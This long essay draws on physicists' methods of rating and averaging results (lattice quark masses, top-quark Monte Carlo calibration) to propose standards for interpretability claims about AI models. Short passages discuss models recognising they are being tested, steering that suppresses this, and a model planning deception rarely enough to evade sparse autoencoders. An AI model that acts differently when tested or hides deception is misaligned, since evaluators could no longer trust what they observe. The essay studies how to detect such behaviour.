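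The 2026 calculation by Herdoíza and colleagues illustrates how the thresholds work. They used simulations from a wider collaboration, Coordinated Lattice Simulations, with a lightest pion of about 131 MeV and many heavier ones. The five grid spacings run from 0.085 to 0.038 fm, so the square of the ratio of largest to smallest is 5.0. In the box with the lightest pion, m_πL is about 4.0, and the formula gives (131/200)² × e⁰ = 0.43. Herdoíza and colleagues also renormalised the masses without perturbation theory, so their calculation meets the green-star standard in all four rows.

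A single red square excludes a result from the average, even if its value looks right. For example, a 2016 calculation by Maezawa and Petreczky gave a charm mass of 1.267 ± 0.012 GeV, which agrees well with the FLAG average of 1.278 ± 0.006 GeV. FLAG left it out because it failed the test for pion masses. If FLAG had selected results by their values, the agreement among them would have been very little evidence that they were correct.

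FLAG can also overrule a group's own assessment when it rates a result. In 2015 the QCDSF and UKQCD collaborations reported that their up and down quark masses did not depend visibly on the size of the box. FLAG gave the result a red square because theory predicted that electromagnetic effects would change the meson masses by roughly 10% in boxes of that size. FLAG would have excluded the result anyway, because the collaborations had used only one grid spacing.

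FLAG describes its criteria as subjective and evolving. The first edition of its review gave a red square to every result renormalised at one loop, and the 2013 edition relaxed this rule. The ratings cover only the simulation, so FLAG must judge separately whether the analysis is sound and the list of errors is complete. With few exceptions, it averages only peer-reviewed results.

A more recent check asks how much a result relies on extrapolation. It compares the value on the finest grid, Q(a_min), with the extrapolated value at zero spacing, Q(0):

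δ = |Q(a_min) − Q(0)| / σ,

where σ is the error of the extrapolated value. If δ is above 3, FLAG may multiply the error by 1 + 2(δ − 3)/3. For one calculation of the bottom mass, δ was about 14, and FLAG made the total error 3.5 times larger before including the result in its average.

### Weighting, stretching and shared errors

After this selection, FLAG gives more precise results more weight. If result i is x_i with a total error σ_i, then its weight and the average are

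w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ(1/σ_j²) and x̄ = Σ w_i x_i.

The next step is to check whether the results differ by more than their errors allow:

χ² = Σ (x_i − x̄)²/σ_i².

The number of degrees of freedom (dof) is the number of results minus one. If the errors are realistic, χ²/dof should be around 1. If it is larger, FLAG multiplies the error of the average by √(χ²/dof).

This formula treats the errors as independent, which they often are not. Where two calculations may share a source of error, FLAG assumes that the part of their errors from that source is 100% correlated. If two equally weighted results each have an error of 1, their average has an error of 0.71 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are fully correlated. Full correlation therefore means that the second result adds no precision, and it gives the largest possible error for an average of this kind.

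Barnett and colleagues use a similar procedure, but they never let the systematic error of an average fall below the smallest systematic error among the results averaged. Averaging ten calculations can reduce random noise, but they do not assume that it also reduces errors caused by flaws in the methods.

### The disagreement over the light quarks

The mean of the up and down masses, m_ud, is a hard test of these rules. For simulations that include charm pairs, Barnett and colleagues had only two results to average. The ETM collaboration found 3.636 ± 0.089 MeV. The Fermilab Lattice, MILC and TUMQCD collaborations jointly found up and down masses whose mean is 3.404 MeV, and the published average implies that this mean has an error of about 0.025 MeV.

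The calculation goes as follows:

1. The weights are proportional to 1/0.089² = 126 and 1/0.025² = 1,600, so the ETM result gets 7% of the total.
2. The average is 0.07 × 3.636 + 0.93 × 3.404 ≈ 3.421 MeV.
3. Its error is 1/√(126 + 1,600) = 0.024 MeV.
4. The ETM result lies 2.4 of its own errors above the average and the other lies 0.7 below, so χ² ≈ 6.4 with one degree of freedom.
5. The stretching factor is √6.4 ≈ 2.5, which raises the error to 0.060 MeV.

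The published value is therefore 3.421 ± 0.060 MeV. Enlarging the error is a fairly crude remedy because it assumes that both groups underestimated their errors by the same factor. If the ETM calculation contains a mistake, the true value is probably near 3.404 MeV, well within the enlarged range. If the other calculation is wrong, the average is too low by 3.6 times the enlarged error.

Other quantities from the same groups help to locate the problem:

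| Quantity | ETM | Fermilab, MILC and partners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| m_ud (MeV) | 3.636 | 3.404 | +7% |
| Charm mass at 3 GeV (GeV) | 1.036 | 0.984 | +5% |
| m_s/m_ud | 27.17 | 27.18 | less than 0.1% |
| m_c/m_s | 11.48 | 11.78 | −3% |

The ETM ratio m_s/m_ud has an error of about 2%, so a 7% mistake in m_ud alone would have been obvious. The strange mass must therefore be too high by a similar amount. This supports Barnett and colleagues' suspicion that a renormalisation factor or the grid spacing is wrong, since either mistake would shift all the quark masses together. The difference in m_c/m_s is only slightly larger than its error, so it fits this explanation too. *FLAG Review 2024* reaches a similar conclusion about the charm mass.

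The ratios cannot show which group made the mistake. Simulations without charm pairs favour the lower value, averaging 3.387 ± 0.039 MeV across six calculations. The ETM result also involved a long extrapolation, with δ between 4 and 4.5 for the part based on mesons.

FLAG kept an older ETM result that Barnett and colleagues had dropped, and obtained an average of 3.427 ± 0.051 MeV. The two averages differ by 0.006 MeV, about a tenth of the error, so including the older result makes little difference.

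### An error estimate that was too small by accident

The quoted error can also be wrong when the value is right. The charm mass from sum rules depends on a series in α_s that theorists have calculated only up to α_s³. To estimate the effect of the missing terms, they vary the renormalisation scale and see how much the mass changes. The complete series would give the same mass at any scale, so any change must come from the missing terms.

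Earlier analyses used this method to estimate an error of only about 2 MeV from the missing terms. Dehnadi, Hoang and colleagues (2011), in *Charm Mass Determination from QCD Charmonium Sum Rules at Order alpha_s^3*, traced this small estimate to two choices. The calculation has separate scales for the mass and α_s, which the earlier analyses set equal. Those analyses also used only one arrangement of the series, although theory gives no reason to prefer it.

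Dehnadi and colleagues compared four ways of calculating the mass. The first solves the usual equation for the mass directly. The second takes a root of both sides first, which makes the equation closer to linear in the mass. The third solves the equation step by step, using the mass from lower orders in the higher-order terms. The fourth lets the scale of α_s vary along the path of an integral. All four are equally valid and differ only in terms beyond α_s³.

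Keeping the two scales equal and varying them from 2 to 4 GeV changed the charm mass by 0.6 MeV in the usual arrangement and by 9 MeV in the step-by-step one, and the two ranges of mass did not overlap. Holding one scale at the charm mass and varying the other changed the result by around 15 MeV in all four arrangements. The 0.6 MeV change was so small because, in the usual arrangement, raising one scale almost exactly cancelled the effect of raising the other. Dehnadi and colleagues called this cancellation accidental and varied the scales independently, which gave an error of 19 MeV.

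The charm mass barely changed, from 1.279 to 1.282 GeV. Anyone who needed only the value could have used the earlier result. But someone comparing that result with a lattice value 15 MeV away might have seen evidence of a conflict where there was none. Several earlier analyses had agreed on a small error, but they had used the same terms of the series, so their agreement was not independent evidence that the error was small.

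The follow-up study *Bottom and Charm Mass Determinations with a Convergence Test* (2015) found that independent variation gives compatible results for all four arrangements, but that the size of the error depends strongly on the lowest scale allowed. Physicists therefore still have to use judgement in estimating the uncertainty.

The weighted average that Herdoíza and colleagues take over their fits builds such choices into the result. It covers different selections of data as well as different formulas, for example with and without the coarsest grids. If combination i gives a mass x_i and has weight W_i, the final value and its systematic error are

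x̄ = Σ W_i x_i and σ² = Σ W_i x_i² − x̄².

If all the combinations gave the same mass, σ would be zero. The spread accounts for 14% of the uncertainty in m_ud and 10% of that in m_s, so these choices add less uncertainty than random noise or renormalisation.

### Thousands of ways to find a circuit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did something similar for circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model's task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to rank the connections, how to disable them, how to measure success and how large a circuit to accept. Every option came from published software. One of the seven ranking methods crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of options.

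A fixed computer program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether it involved few or many components. A company might file this kind of statement under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that met their own threshold, and 73.2% of pairs among them led to different statements.

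The disagreements were substantial. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their combined connections.

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement, as these figures show:

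| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All 7,561 combinations | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

The discovered circuits are more consistent than random circuits of the same size only up to 200 connections. In that range, 34–58% of pairs of discovered circuits disagree, compared with 64–73% of pairs of random circuits, so the search does find something about the model. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits are more consistent because a random selection that large includes nearly every component and so almost always leads to the same statement.

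The same effect inflates the agreement among the largest circuits. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, which the published counts imply was the one about early layers. These circuits account for 87% of that statement's support. Random circuits of that size never disagree with one another either, so the apparent consensus on early layers is weak evidence about GPT-2.

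Mahale's figures may also exaggerate the disagreement between careful researchers. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size produced the right name only slightly more than half the time, about as often as guessing. FLAG would probably exclude such results before comparing the rest. Mahale deliberately kept every circuit that passed the published threshold, so the study measures how much results can vary under current practice, which may be more than they would under good practice.

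Makou and colleagues had argued that different circuits can carry out the same calculation. To test this, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits succeeded on the same examples. The two circuits in a pair agreed on 60% of examples, but chance explains nearly all of this agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits that were right 95% of the time. This is evidence against a single shared mechanism, but it isn't conclusive, because researchers must replace the disabled connections, and different replacements could cause different mistakes in circuits that work the same way.

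The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not run the experiment when the paper appeared in August 2026.

The fits of Herdoíza and colleagues all produce a value for the same mass, so a researcher can use their spread as an error bar. Mahale's grid instead gives answers such as "early layers" and "late layers", which cannot be averaged, so a researcher can report only what fraction of the analyses supports each answer.

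### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers use the term *robustness* for a result that several independent methods support. Their standard example is the case for atoms. In his 1913 book *Les Atomes*, the physicist Jean Perrin compared more than a dozen determinations of Avogadro's number N, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of substance called a mole (18 grams of water, for example). In one of his own experiments he counted tiny grains of resin suspended in water. Their number falls with height h as

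n(h) = n(0) e^(−Nmgh/RT),

where m is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Counting grains at several heights therefore gives N.

A completely different method uses electricity. Experiments on electrolysis give F, the charge needed to deposit one mole of a metal such as silver, and experiments on charged droplets give e, the charge of one electron. Then N = F/e, which is 96,485/(1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹) = 6.02 × 10²³ with modern values. Other methods in Perrin's comparison used the blue of the sky and the decay of radium. Their results ranged from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, and physicists who had doubted that atoms existed came to accept that they did.

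The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that this agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were no atoms. An error in counting resin grains could not affect the measurement of an electric charge. Bas van Fraassen objected in 2009 that Perrin's methods assumed a molecular theory from the start. On his view, Perrin showed that measurements could determine the theory's quantities consistently, but did not prove that atoms are real.

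Van Fraassen's point applies to quark masses, but it weakens the case for them only to a limited extent. Every lattice group assumes QCD, so agreement between them mainly shows that they solved its equations correctly. Other evidence supports QCD itself, such as its successful predictions of hadron masses that nobody used as inputs. Similarly, if several methods for studying AI models all assume that concepts correspond to directions, agreement between their results does not test that assumption.

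William Wimsatt, who wrote an influential analysis of robustness in 1981, warned that methods may look independent without being so. A simple formula shows what this costs. Suppose that n results each have an error σ_own of their own and an error σ_shared that is common to all of them. With equal weights, the error of their average satisfies

σ_av² = σ_own²/n + σ_shared².

If σ_own is 3 and σ_shared is 2, a single result has an error of 3.6 and the average of nine has an error of 2.2. Averaging more results cannot reduce the error below 2.

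For example, *FLAG Review 2024* averages six lattice results for the charm mass from simulations that include charm pairs. Three come from the ETM collaboration and lie between 1.339 and 1.348 GeV. The other three lie between 1.271 and 1.273 GeV, and FLAG treats their statistical errors as fully correlated. The results agree closely within each group, but the groups differ by about 5%, so in this respect the six results are more like two independent ones. FLAG increases the error by a factor of about 2 and admits that its reasons for still quoting an average are "not entirely satisfactory".

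Methods are rarely completely independent. In 2018, Jonah Schupbach proposed a more practical standard, under which a new method adds support if it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results. The agreement between lattice calculations and sum rules on the charm mass meets this standard, because sum rules use no grid and so rule out an error from the grid as the explanation of the lattice result. Repeating a lattice calculation on the same gluon fields would not rule out a fault in those fields.

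Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used two kinds of direction, one derived from pairs of sentences and the other from autoencoder features. The two had similar effects, which an accident of wording in one pair would not explain. But both methods would also produce the same results if the directions represented a general suspicion that something is fake, so their agreement does not rule this out.

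Shared assumptions also make disagreement more informative. All the circuits in Mahale's study came from one model, one task and one software library. If the circuits had agreed, the shared library might have been the reason. They disagreed despite sharing all three, which suggests that researchers using different software would agree even less.

The standard is harder to apply when methods conflict, a problem that Jacob Stegenga emphasised in 2009. For example, the probes and Claude Sonnet 5's own ratings disagreed about two of the three types of test. For quark masses, physicists can check whether a wrong grid spacing would produce the observed pattern of errors, but nobody can yet calculate what pattern of errors a faulty probe should produce.

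### A proposal for rating claims about AI models

The table below is a rough proposal for FLAG-style criteria for claims about the inside of an AI model. Most of the thresholds are illustrative.

| Source of error | Satisfactory | Excludes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Researchers state in advance what result would show that the claim is false | No possible result would count against the claim |
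| Performance | The circuit or direction accounts for at least 90% of the effect | It does no better than guessing, or than a random one of the same size |
| Analysis choices | At least 80% of defensible settings lead to the same claim | Researchers report only one setting |
| Repetition | The feature returns in at least nine of ten training runs, with nearly the same effect | Researchers do only one run |
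| New inputs | The claim holds for inputs with a different format, wording and topic | Every test input comes from the same source as the training examples |
| Distance from real use | Researchers test the released model on realistic inputs | They test only a different model |

The threshold for analysis choices is the loosest of three that Mahale set before running the experiment. Mahale also recommends that researchers publish the full list of settings, with a source for each, and use a fixed program to turn results into claims. A regulator would then not have to decide which setting is correct. The last row corresponds to FLAG's rule on pion masses, because both measure how far researchers must extrapolate from what they tested. The row on repetition applies only to claims about features from a trained tool such as an autoencoder.

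As in FLAG's system, a single failure would exclude a claim from any summary of the evidence. The claim that GPT-2 handles the name task mainly in its early layers would fall well short on analysis choices, with 48% support even if one ignores the number of components. Anthropic's claim that suppressing certain directions makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less would rate well in most rows but lose a star in the last because the scenarios were invented. The claim that those directions represent "being tested" would fail on definition until someone specified a result that could distinguish "being tested" from general suspicion.

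Where several groups measure the same exactly specified intervention, researchers could then take a weighted average of the surviving results and increase its stated uncertainty if the groups disagree. For claims that are not numbers, they could report the share of surviving analyses that support the claim. In both cases, they should treat results as fully correlated if those results rely on the same training examples, autoencoder or scenarios.

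The proposal's main weakness is that no theory supports its thresholds. FLAG's formula for the size of the box comes from chiral perturbation theory, which predicts that the error shrinks roughly as m_π² e^(−m_πL). No comparable theory predicts how the error in a claim about a feature shrinks with the number of training runs, so the threshold of nine out of ten is a guess. Researchers could improve on it by applying the criteria to small models with known mechanisms and recording how often claims that pass are true.

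Another risk is that researchers would meet the criteria by all adopting the same settings. Physicists lost nothing by agreeing on how to separate electromagnetic effects from the rest of a hadron's mass, because the separation was a convention, but which layers a model uses for a task may be a matter of fact. If everyone used the same measure of success, the disagreement Mahale reports would fall from 73% to 59%, but this would not make the remaining claims more likely to be true.

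## Telling a property of the object from a property of the instrument

Groups that use the same instrument may agree only because they share it. Physicists face this problem with the top quark, whose mass they have measured to within about 0.2%. The most precise measurements find the mass setting at which a computer simulation best matches the data, and physicists still disagree about how that setting relates to a quark mass defined in QCD.

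### The mass inside the simulation

A top quark exists for about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds, while confinement needs roughly 3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds to act (Baer and Barger, 2026, *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*). The top quark therefore decays, nearly always into a bottom quark and a W boson, before it can form a hadron.

For other short-lived particles, experimenters add up the energy E and momentum p of the decay products and calculate the mass from m² = E² − p². This method does not work exactly for the top quark, because the bottom quark it decays into is confined. The bottom quark has to form hadrons together with other quarks and gluons from the collision, so some particles in its jet come from elsewhere and some of its energy ends up outside the jet. No measurement can sort the hadrons exactly into those that came from the top quark and those that did not.

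Experimenters therefore compare their data with an *event generator*, a program that simulates collisions with random numbers (a Monte Carlo method). Bellagroudi and Fassi (2026), in *Disentangling Colour Reconnection and Top-Quark Mass Using Charged-Particle Flow*, describe its main steps:

1. Take a quark or gluon from each proton and calculate the production of a top quark and its antiquark.
2. Let both of them decay.
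3. Add further radiation, mostly gluons, down to an energy of about 1 GeV. This step is the *parton shower*.
4. Use a model to turn the remaining quarks and gluons into hadrons, because perturbation theory fails at lower energies.

The top mass is an input to the program. Experimenters try several values and keep the one that best reproduces the data. They call this value the *Monte Carlo mass*. The most precise single measurement, from the CMS experiment at CERN, is 171.77 ± 0.37 GeV.

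The definition of a mass in QCD specifies which part of the surrounding gluon field counts towards it. The generator follows such a definition only approximately, and its shower leaves out gluons below a cutoff Q₀ of about 1 GeV. *Top Quark Mass Calibration for Monte Carlo Event Generators* (Dehnadi, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, for one type of shower and before hadrons form, the Monte Carlo mass differs from the pole mass by an amount proportional to Q₀ α_s(Q₀²). With α_s at about 0.4, the difference is probably a few hundred MeV. The hadron model may further change what the Monte Carlo mass means, because developers adjust the model's parameters, and often Q₀ as well, until the simulation fits other data.

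*Top-quark mass interpretation from simulation of top-flavoured mesons* (Corcella and Lind, 2026) quotes three Particle Data Group averages for the top-quark mass: 172.56 ± 0.31 GeV for the Monte Carlo mass, 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV for the pole mass and about 162.5 GeV for the MS-bar mass. The Monte Carlo mass is clearly not the MS-bar mass, so the dispute is about how far it is from the pole mass.

Paolo Nason argues that physicists should treat the Monte Carlo mass as the pole mass and add the generator's inaccuracies to the uncertainty, as they would for any approximate calculation. In support, Baer and Barger point out that the program CMS used takes the pole mass as its input, at least to first order in α_s. André Hoang and his collaborators reply that the shower's cutoff turns the input into a different kind of mass, and they try to calculate a correction. They expect this mass to be close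 to the MSR mass, a short-distance mass that includes gluon effects only above a chosen scale R, with R at about 1 GeV. According to Corcella and Lind, Hoang regards the exact relation as unresolved.

### Calibrating the generator

Butenschoen, Dehnadi and colleagues (2016), in *Top Quark Mass Calibration for Monte Carlo Event Generators*, calibrated a generator called Pythia much as one might calibrate a set of scales with a known weight. They set its top mass to 173 GeV, simulated ten million collisions between electrons and positrons at each of several energies, and treated the results as data. They then fitted these data with a QCD calculation in which the mass has an exact definition. The quantity they compared was

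τ₂ = 1 − max Σ|n · pᵢ| / Q,

where pᵢ is the momentum of particle i, Q is the total energy, and n is the direction that makes the sum as large as possible. If top quarks were stable, the smallest possible value would be

τ_min = 1 − √(1 − 4m²/Q²).

At Q = 1,000 GeV, this is 0.0618 for a mass of 173 GeV and 0.0625 for 174 GeV, so we can infer the mass from the position of the peak in τ₂.

The fit gave a pole mass of 172.10 GeV with a simpler calculation and 172.43 GeV with a more complete one. The Monte Carlo mass was therefore 0.90 or 0.57 GeV above the pole mass, depending on the calculation. The MSR mass at 1 GeV was 172.82 ± 0.22 GeV, much closer to the Monte Carlo mass.

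Dehnadi and colleagues added two observables and two generators, Herwig and Sherpa, to the calibration. At first, one of the three observables gave masses about 400 MeV lower than the others. All three agreed after the researchers improved their treatment of corrections proportional to (m/Q)². For the same input mass, the generators produced visibly different distributions, but according to the fits, most of the difference came from how each program forms hadrons. For all three generators, the Monte Carlo mass agreed with the MSR mass to within about 0.2 GeV.

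Corcella and Lind modified Pythia so that top quarks form imaginary mesons with a light quark before decaying. The mass of such a meson, m_T, is roughly the top quark's pole mass plus Λ̄, the energy of everything else in the meson. Λ̄ is nearly the same for all heavy quarks, so they obtained its value, 0.473 ± 0.064 GeV, from real mesons containing a bottom quark. They then compared ordinary and modified events using the combined mass of two decay products, a hadron containing the bottom quark and an electron. In ordinary simulated proton collisions with an input mass of 173 GeV, this combined mass averages 77.32 GeV. The modified program gives the same average when m_T is 173.71 GeV, which corresponds to a pole mass of 173.24 GeV. In this comparison, the Monte Carlo mass is therefore 0.24 GeV below the pole mass.

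A summary of the same work, Lind (2026), in *Interpreting the top quark mass using simulations of top-flavoured mesons*, gives the difference as 240 to 330 MeV. The table uses one sign convention for all the calibrations:

| Calibration | Generator | Monte Carlo mass minus pole mass (GeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Butenschoen and colleagues, simpler calculation | Pythia | +0.90 ± 0.38 |
| Butenschoen and colleagues, fuller calculation | Pythia | +0.57 ± 0.28 |
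| Dehnadi and colleagues | Pythia | +0.35 ± 0.30 |
| Dehnadi and colleagues | Herwig | +0.61 ± 0.47 |
| Dehnadi and colleagues | Sherpa | +0.62 ± 0.39 |
| Lind, average, proton collisions | Pythia | −0.24 ± 0.07 |
| Lind, average, electron–positron collisions | Pythia | −0.33 ± 0.07 |
| Corcella and Lind, shape, proton collisions | Pythia | +0.320 ± 0.015 |
| Corcella and Lind, shape, electron–positron collisions | Pythia | +0.280 ± 0.014 |

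The results from the shape of the distribution are the least trustworthy, even though they have the smallest errors. Even the best fit had a χ² of 20 to 30 per degree of freedom, so the distributions for the two kinds of event differ in shape whatever the mass.

The conflict between the τ₂ fits and the meson averages may come mostly from the pole mass. By definition,

m_pole − m_MSR(R) = R (5.333a + 131.8a² + 4,700a³ + …), with a = α_s/4π.

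For R = 1 GeV and α_s of about 0.4, the first three terms are 0.17, 0.13 and 0.15 GeV, so the pole mass should be about 0.3 to 0.45 GeV above the MSR mass. Since Pythia's mass almost equals the MSR mass, it should be below the pole mass by a similar amount, as the meson averages suggest. The direct fits to the pole mass probably give a difference of the opposite sign because they include only the first terms of a series whose terms do not shrink steadily. In the fits by Butenschoen and colleagues, adding one order raised the pole mass by 0.33 GeV.

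The meson averages have the same weakness. Λ̄ depends on the bottom quark's pole mass, for which Corcella and Lind used the two-loop value of 4.78 GeV. The three-loop value of about 4.9 GeV would lower Λ̄ by 0.12 GeV, which is more than the quoted error of 0.07 GeV, and increase the differences to about 0.36 and 0.45 GeV.

The agreement between Pythia and the MSR mass is thus the firmest of these results, although it comes from simulated electron–positron collisions and the real measurements use protons. The sign of the conversion to the pole mass can matter. Subtracting 0.35 GeV from the CMS value gives a pole mass of 171.42 GeV, and adding 0.24 GeV gives 172.01 GeV. Baer and Barger cite 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV as the largest pole mass at which the present state of the Higgs field would be absolutely stable, assuming no undiscovered particles. The first value is below that limit and the second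 above it, though neither is far from it compared with the uncertainties.

### When the model of hadrons is wrong

A calibration relates the generator's mass to a QCD mass, but experimenters must first find the right generator mass, and the value they find depends on how the generator forms hadrons. Tubes of gluon field connect the quarks in an event, and the generator must specify which quarks are connected. *Colour reconnection* is a rearrangement of these connections. Physicists cannot calculate it from first principles, so they use several competing models.

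Bellagroudi and Fassi simulated collisions with a known top mass, changed only the colour reconnection model, and fitted the mass again. The fitted mass shifted by −0.73 to +0.28 GeV. For comparison, the combined ATLAS and CMS measurement has a total uncertainty of about 0.33 GeV.

The largest shift has a simple explanation. The fit uses m_ℓb, the combined mass of a jet from a bottom quark and an electron or muon. The square of m_ℓb is proportional to the jet's energy, so

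δm_ℓb / m_ℓb ≈ ½ δE_jet / E_jet.

Reconnection can pull energy out of the jet. If the jet loses 1.1% of its energy, the average m_ℓb of 107 GeV falls by 0.59 GeV. Since m_ℓb changes by only 0.706 GeV for each GeV of top mass, the fitted top mass falls by about 0.8 GeV, close to the drop of 0.73 ± 0.14 GeV in the simulation.

The energy of charged particles in the jets of the same events helps distinguish reconnection from a lighter top quark. Reconnection that lowers m_ℓb by 0.55% lowers this energy by about 1.1%, while a lighter top quark that lowered m_ℓb by the same amount would reduce it by only about 0.2%. Bellagroudi and Fassi therefore fitted the top mass and the strength of reconnection together. In 24 blind tests, this reduced the typical error from 0.18 to 0.096 GeV. The true mass lay within the stated 68% range in 16 tests and within the 95% range in all 24.

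They then tried simulations with settings that CMS had tuned independently. These settings shifted the mass by 0.43 to 0.67 GeV, an error the method could not correct. A goodness-of-fit check flagged these simulations but missed some other models. Even a wider fallback range excluded the true mass in five of six cases. The method could therefore work well within one family of simulations and still fail outside it.

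### A mass with a definition, but a larger error

Physicists can avoid the Monte Carlo mass by measuring how often collisions produce top quarks. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Measurement of the top-quark pole mass in dileptonic tt̄ + 1-jet events*, selected collisions that produced a top quark, its antiquark and one extra jet. They measured how the rate depends on

ρ = 340 GeV / M,

where M is the combined mass of all three. Heavier top quarks need more energy, so they make events with a low M, and hence a high ρ, rarer. A QCD calculation predicts the distribution for any chosen pole mass, and the best fit is then a pole mass by construction.

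The result is 170.7 GeV, with a total uncertainty of about 1.5 GeV, four times the uncertainty of the CMS Monte Carlo mass. The calculation treats top quarks as stable, so ATLAS still needed a simulation to correct the data for their decay, the formation of hadrons and the response of the detector. Corcella and Lind note that masses from cross-sections depend only mildly on the mass assumed in the simulation. ATLAS also obtained a compatible result by comparing the data with a calculation that includes the decay and so needs less correction.

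CMS obtained a top-quark pole mass of 170.5 ± 0.8 GeV from cross-sections, but estimated that the forces between slowly moving top quarks, which the theoretical calculation left out, would raise it by about 1 GeV. Kieseler, Lipka and Moch (2015), in *Calibration of the Top-Quark Monte-Carlo Mass*, proposed fitting the Monte Carlo mass and a cross-section to the same data, which would measure their relation without assuming it. According to Dehnadi and colleagues, this method determines the relation only to about 2 GeV. A future electron–positron collider could scan the energies at which top pairs first appear, which Baer and Barger expect would give a short-distance mass to within a few tens of MeV.

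### Features in networks that have learned nothing

AI researchers can run a test that has no counterpart in top quark physics. They can replace a network's weights with random numbers, which erases everything it has learned, and apply the same tool again. Anything they still find must come from the tool, the input text or the network's basic design.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia language models, which are unrelated to the event generator of the same name. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had another language model describe each one. That model then used the description to judge which marked words in new texts activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for these judgements were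 similar for the trained network and for randomised versions. When the researchers replaced each input word with fresh random noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

A network with random weights gives a word much the same starting activations each time it appears. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for the word "Paris" from a network that has learned nothing about Paris. The description of the feature would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than the network.

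Another measure did separate the networks. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activity that falls on token t, then

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and 2.08 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the randomised models it generally stayed low. Features that respond to an idea in many different words are thus better evidence of learning than features with clear labels. The problem was also less severe in smaller models, where random networks scored worse than trained ones.

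The same check works for any tool that produces a score, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns it into a statistical test. In its simplest form, a researcher applies the tool to the trained network and to 99 random ones. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1%. For probes, the paper reports that the test removes some false discoveries and makes many effects much smaller. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues aligned with untrained models would fail this test. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because the network may have learned something other than what the researcher claims.

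### What a probe learns by itself

Probes need a further control because their own training may do part of the work. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed one in 2019, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes. Researchers keep the network's activations, replace the labels with random ones, and train an identical probe. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

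selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels.

A probe with enough freedom can memorise random labels, and its selectivity is then low even if its accuracy is high.

Some probes pass the control easily. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), small networks had to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Probes read the answer from the activations with almost 100% accuracy, while control probes stayed at 50%. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) applies the control to models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Selectivity was above 25 percentage points at one position in the model's processing, but below 10 points at another, where the models feed their internal results back in. The lower figure is consistent with the study's conclusion that this second position holds no answer-specific information.

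Selectivity depends on the control as well as the network. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks many properties of text as two language models train. For two properties, both about how words in a sentence depend on one another, the control probe scored higher than the real one throughout, so selectivity was negative. For properties based on how often words occur together, selectivity was higher than the real probe's score because the control probe failed badly on words it had not seen. A selectivity figure therefore means little without a description of the control, much as a quark mass means little without a scheme.

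Random labels also don't catch every mistake. Suppose a probe for test awareness actually detects exam-like formatting. The formatting is a genuine property of the text, so the probe would score well on the real labels, its control would score poorly, and its selectivity would be high.

A better control keeps the suspected shortcut and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore compared successes and failures at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. For test awareness, researchers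 could compare tests and real requests in the same format.

### Recovering features that researchers put there

Random baselines show what a tool produces when there is nothing to find, but researchers also need to test how much it finds when they know the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders were given the correct number of features and level of sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model.

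When all 3,200 directions were equally common, the top-k type recovered 99.9% of them. Another type recovered only 3, though it reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations. In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. Top-k then recovered 43% of the directions and the other three types 7–9%, although all four reproduced 71% of the variation.

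An autoencoder can reproduce so much of the data with so few correct features because common features dominate the data. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity. Rare features therefore hardly affect the reconstruction, and the autoencoders missed nearly all of them. This matters for safety because a model might plan to deceive only rarely. The percentages may not carry over to real models, whose activations have thousands of entries instead of 100.

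Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models and randomised part of the tool instead of the network. In one version, the autoencoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, they could move only slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. A third version fixed the encoder, which determines the inputs that activate each feature. The scores were close to those of ordinary autoencoders:

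| Test | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

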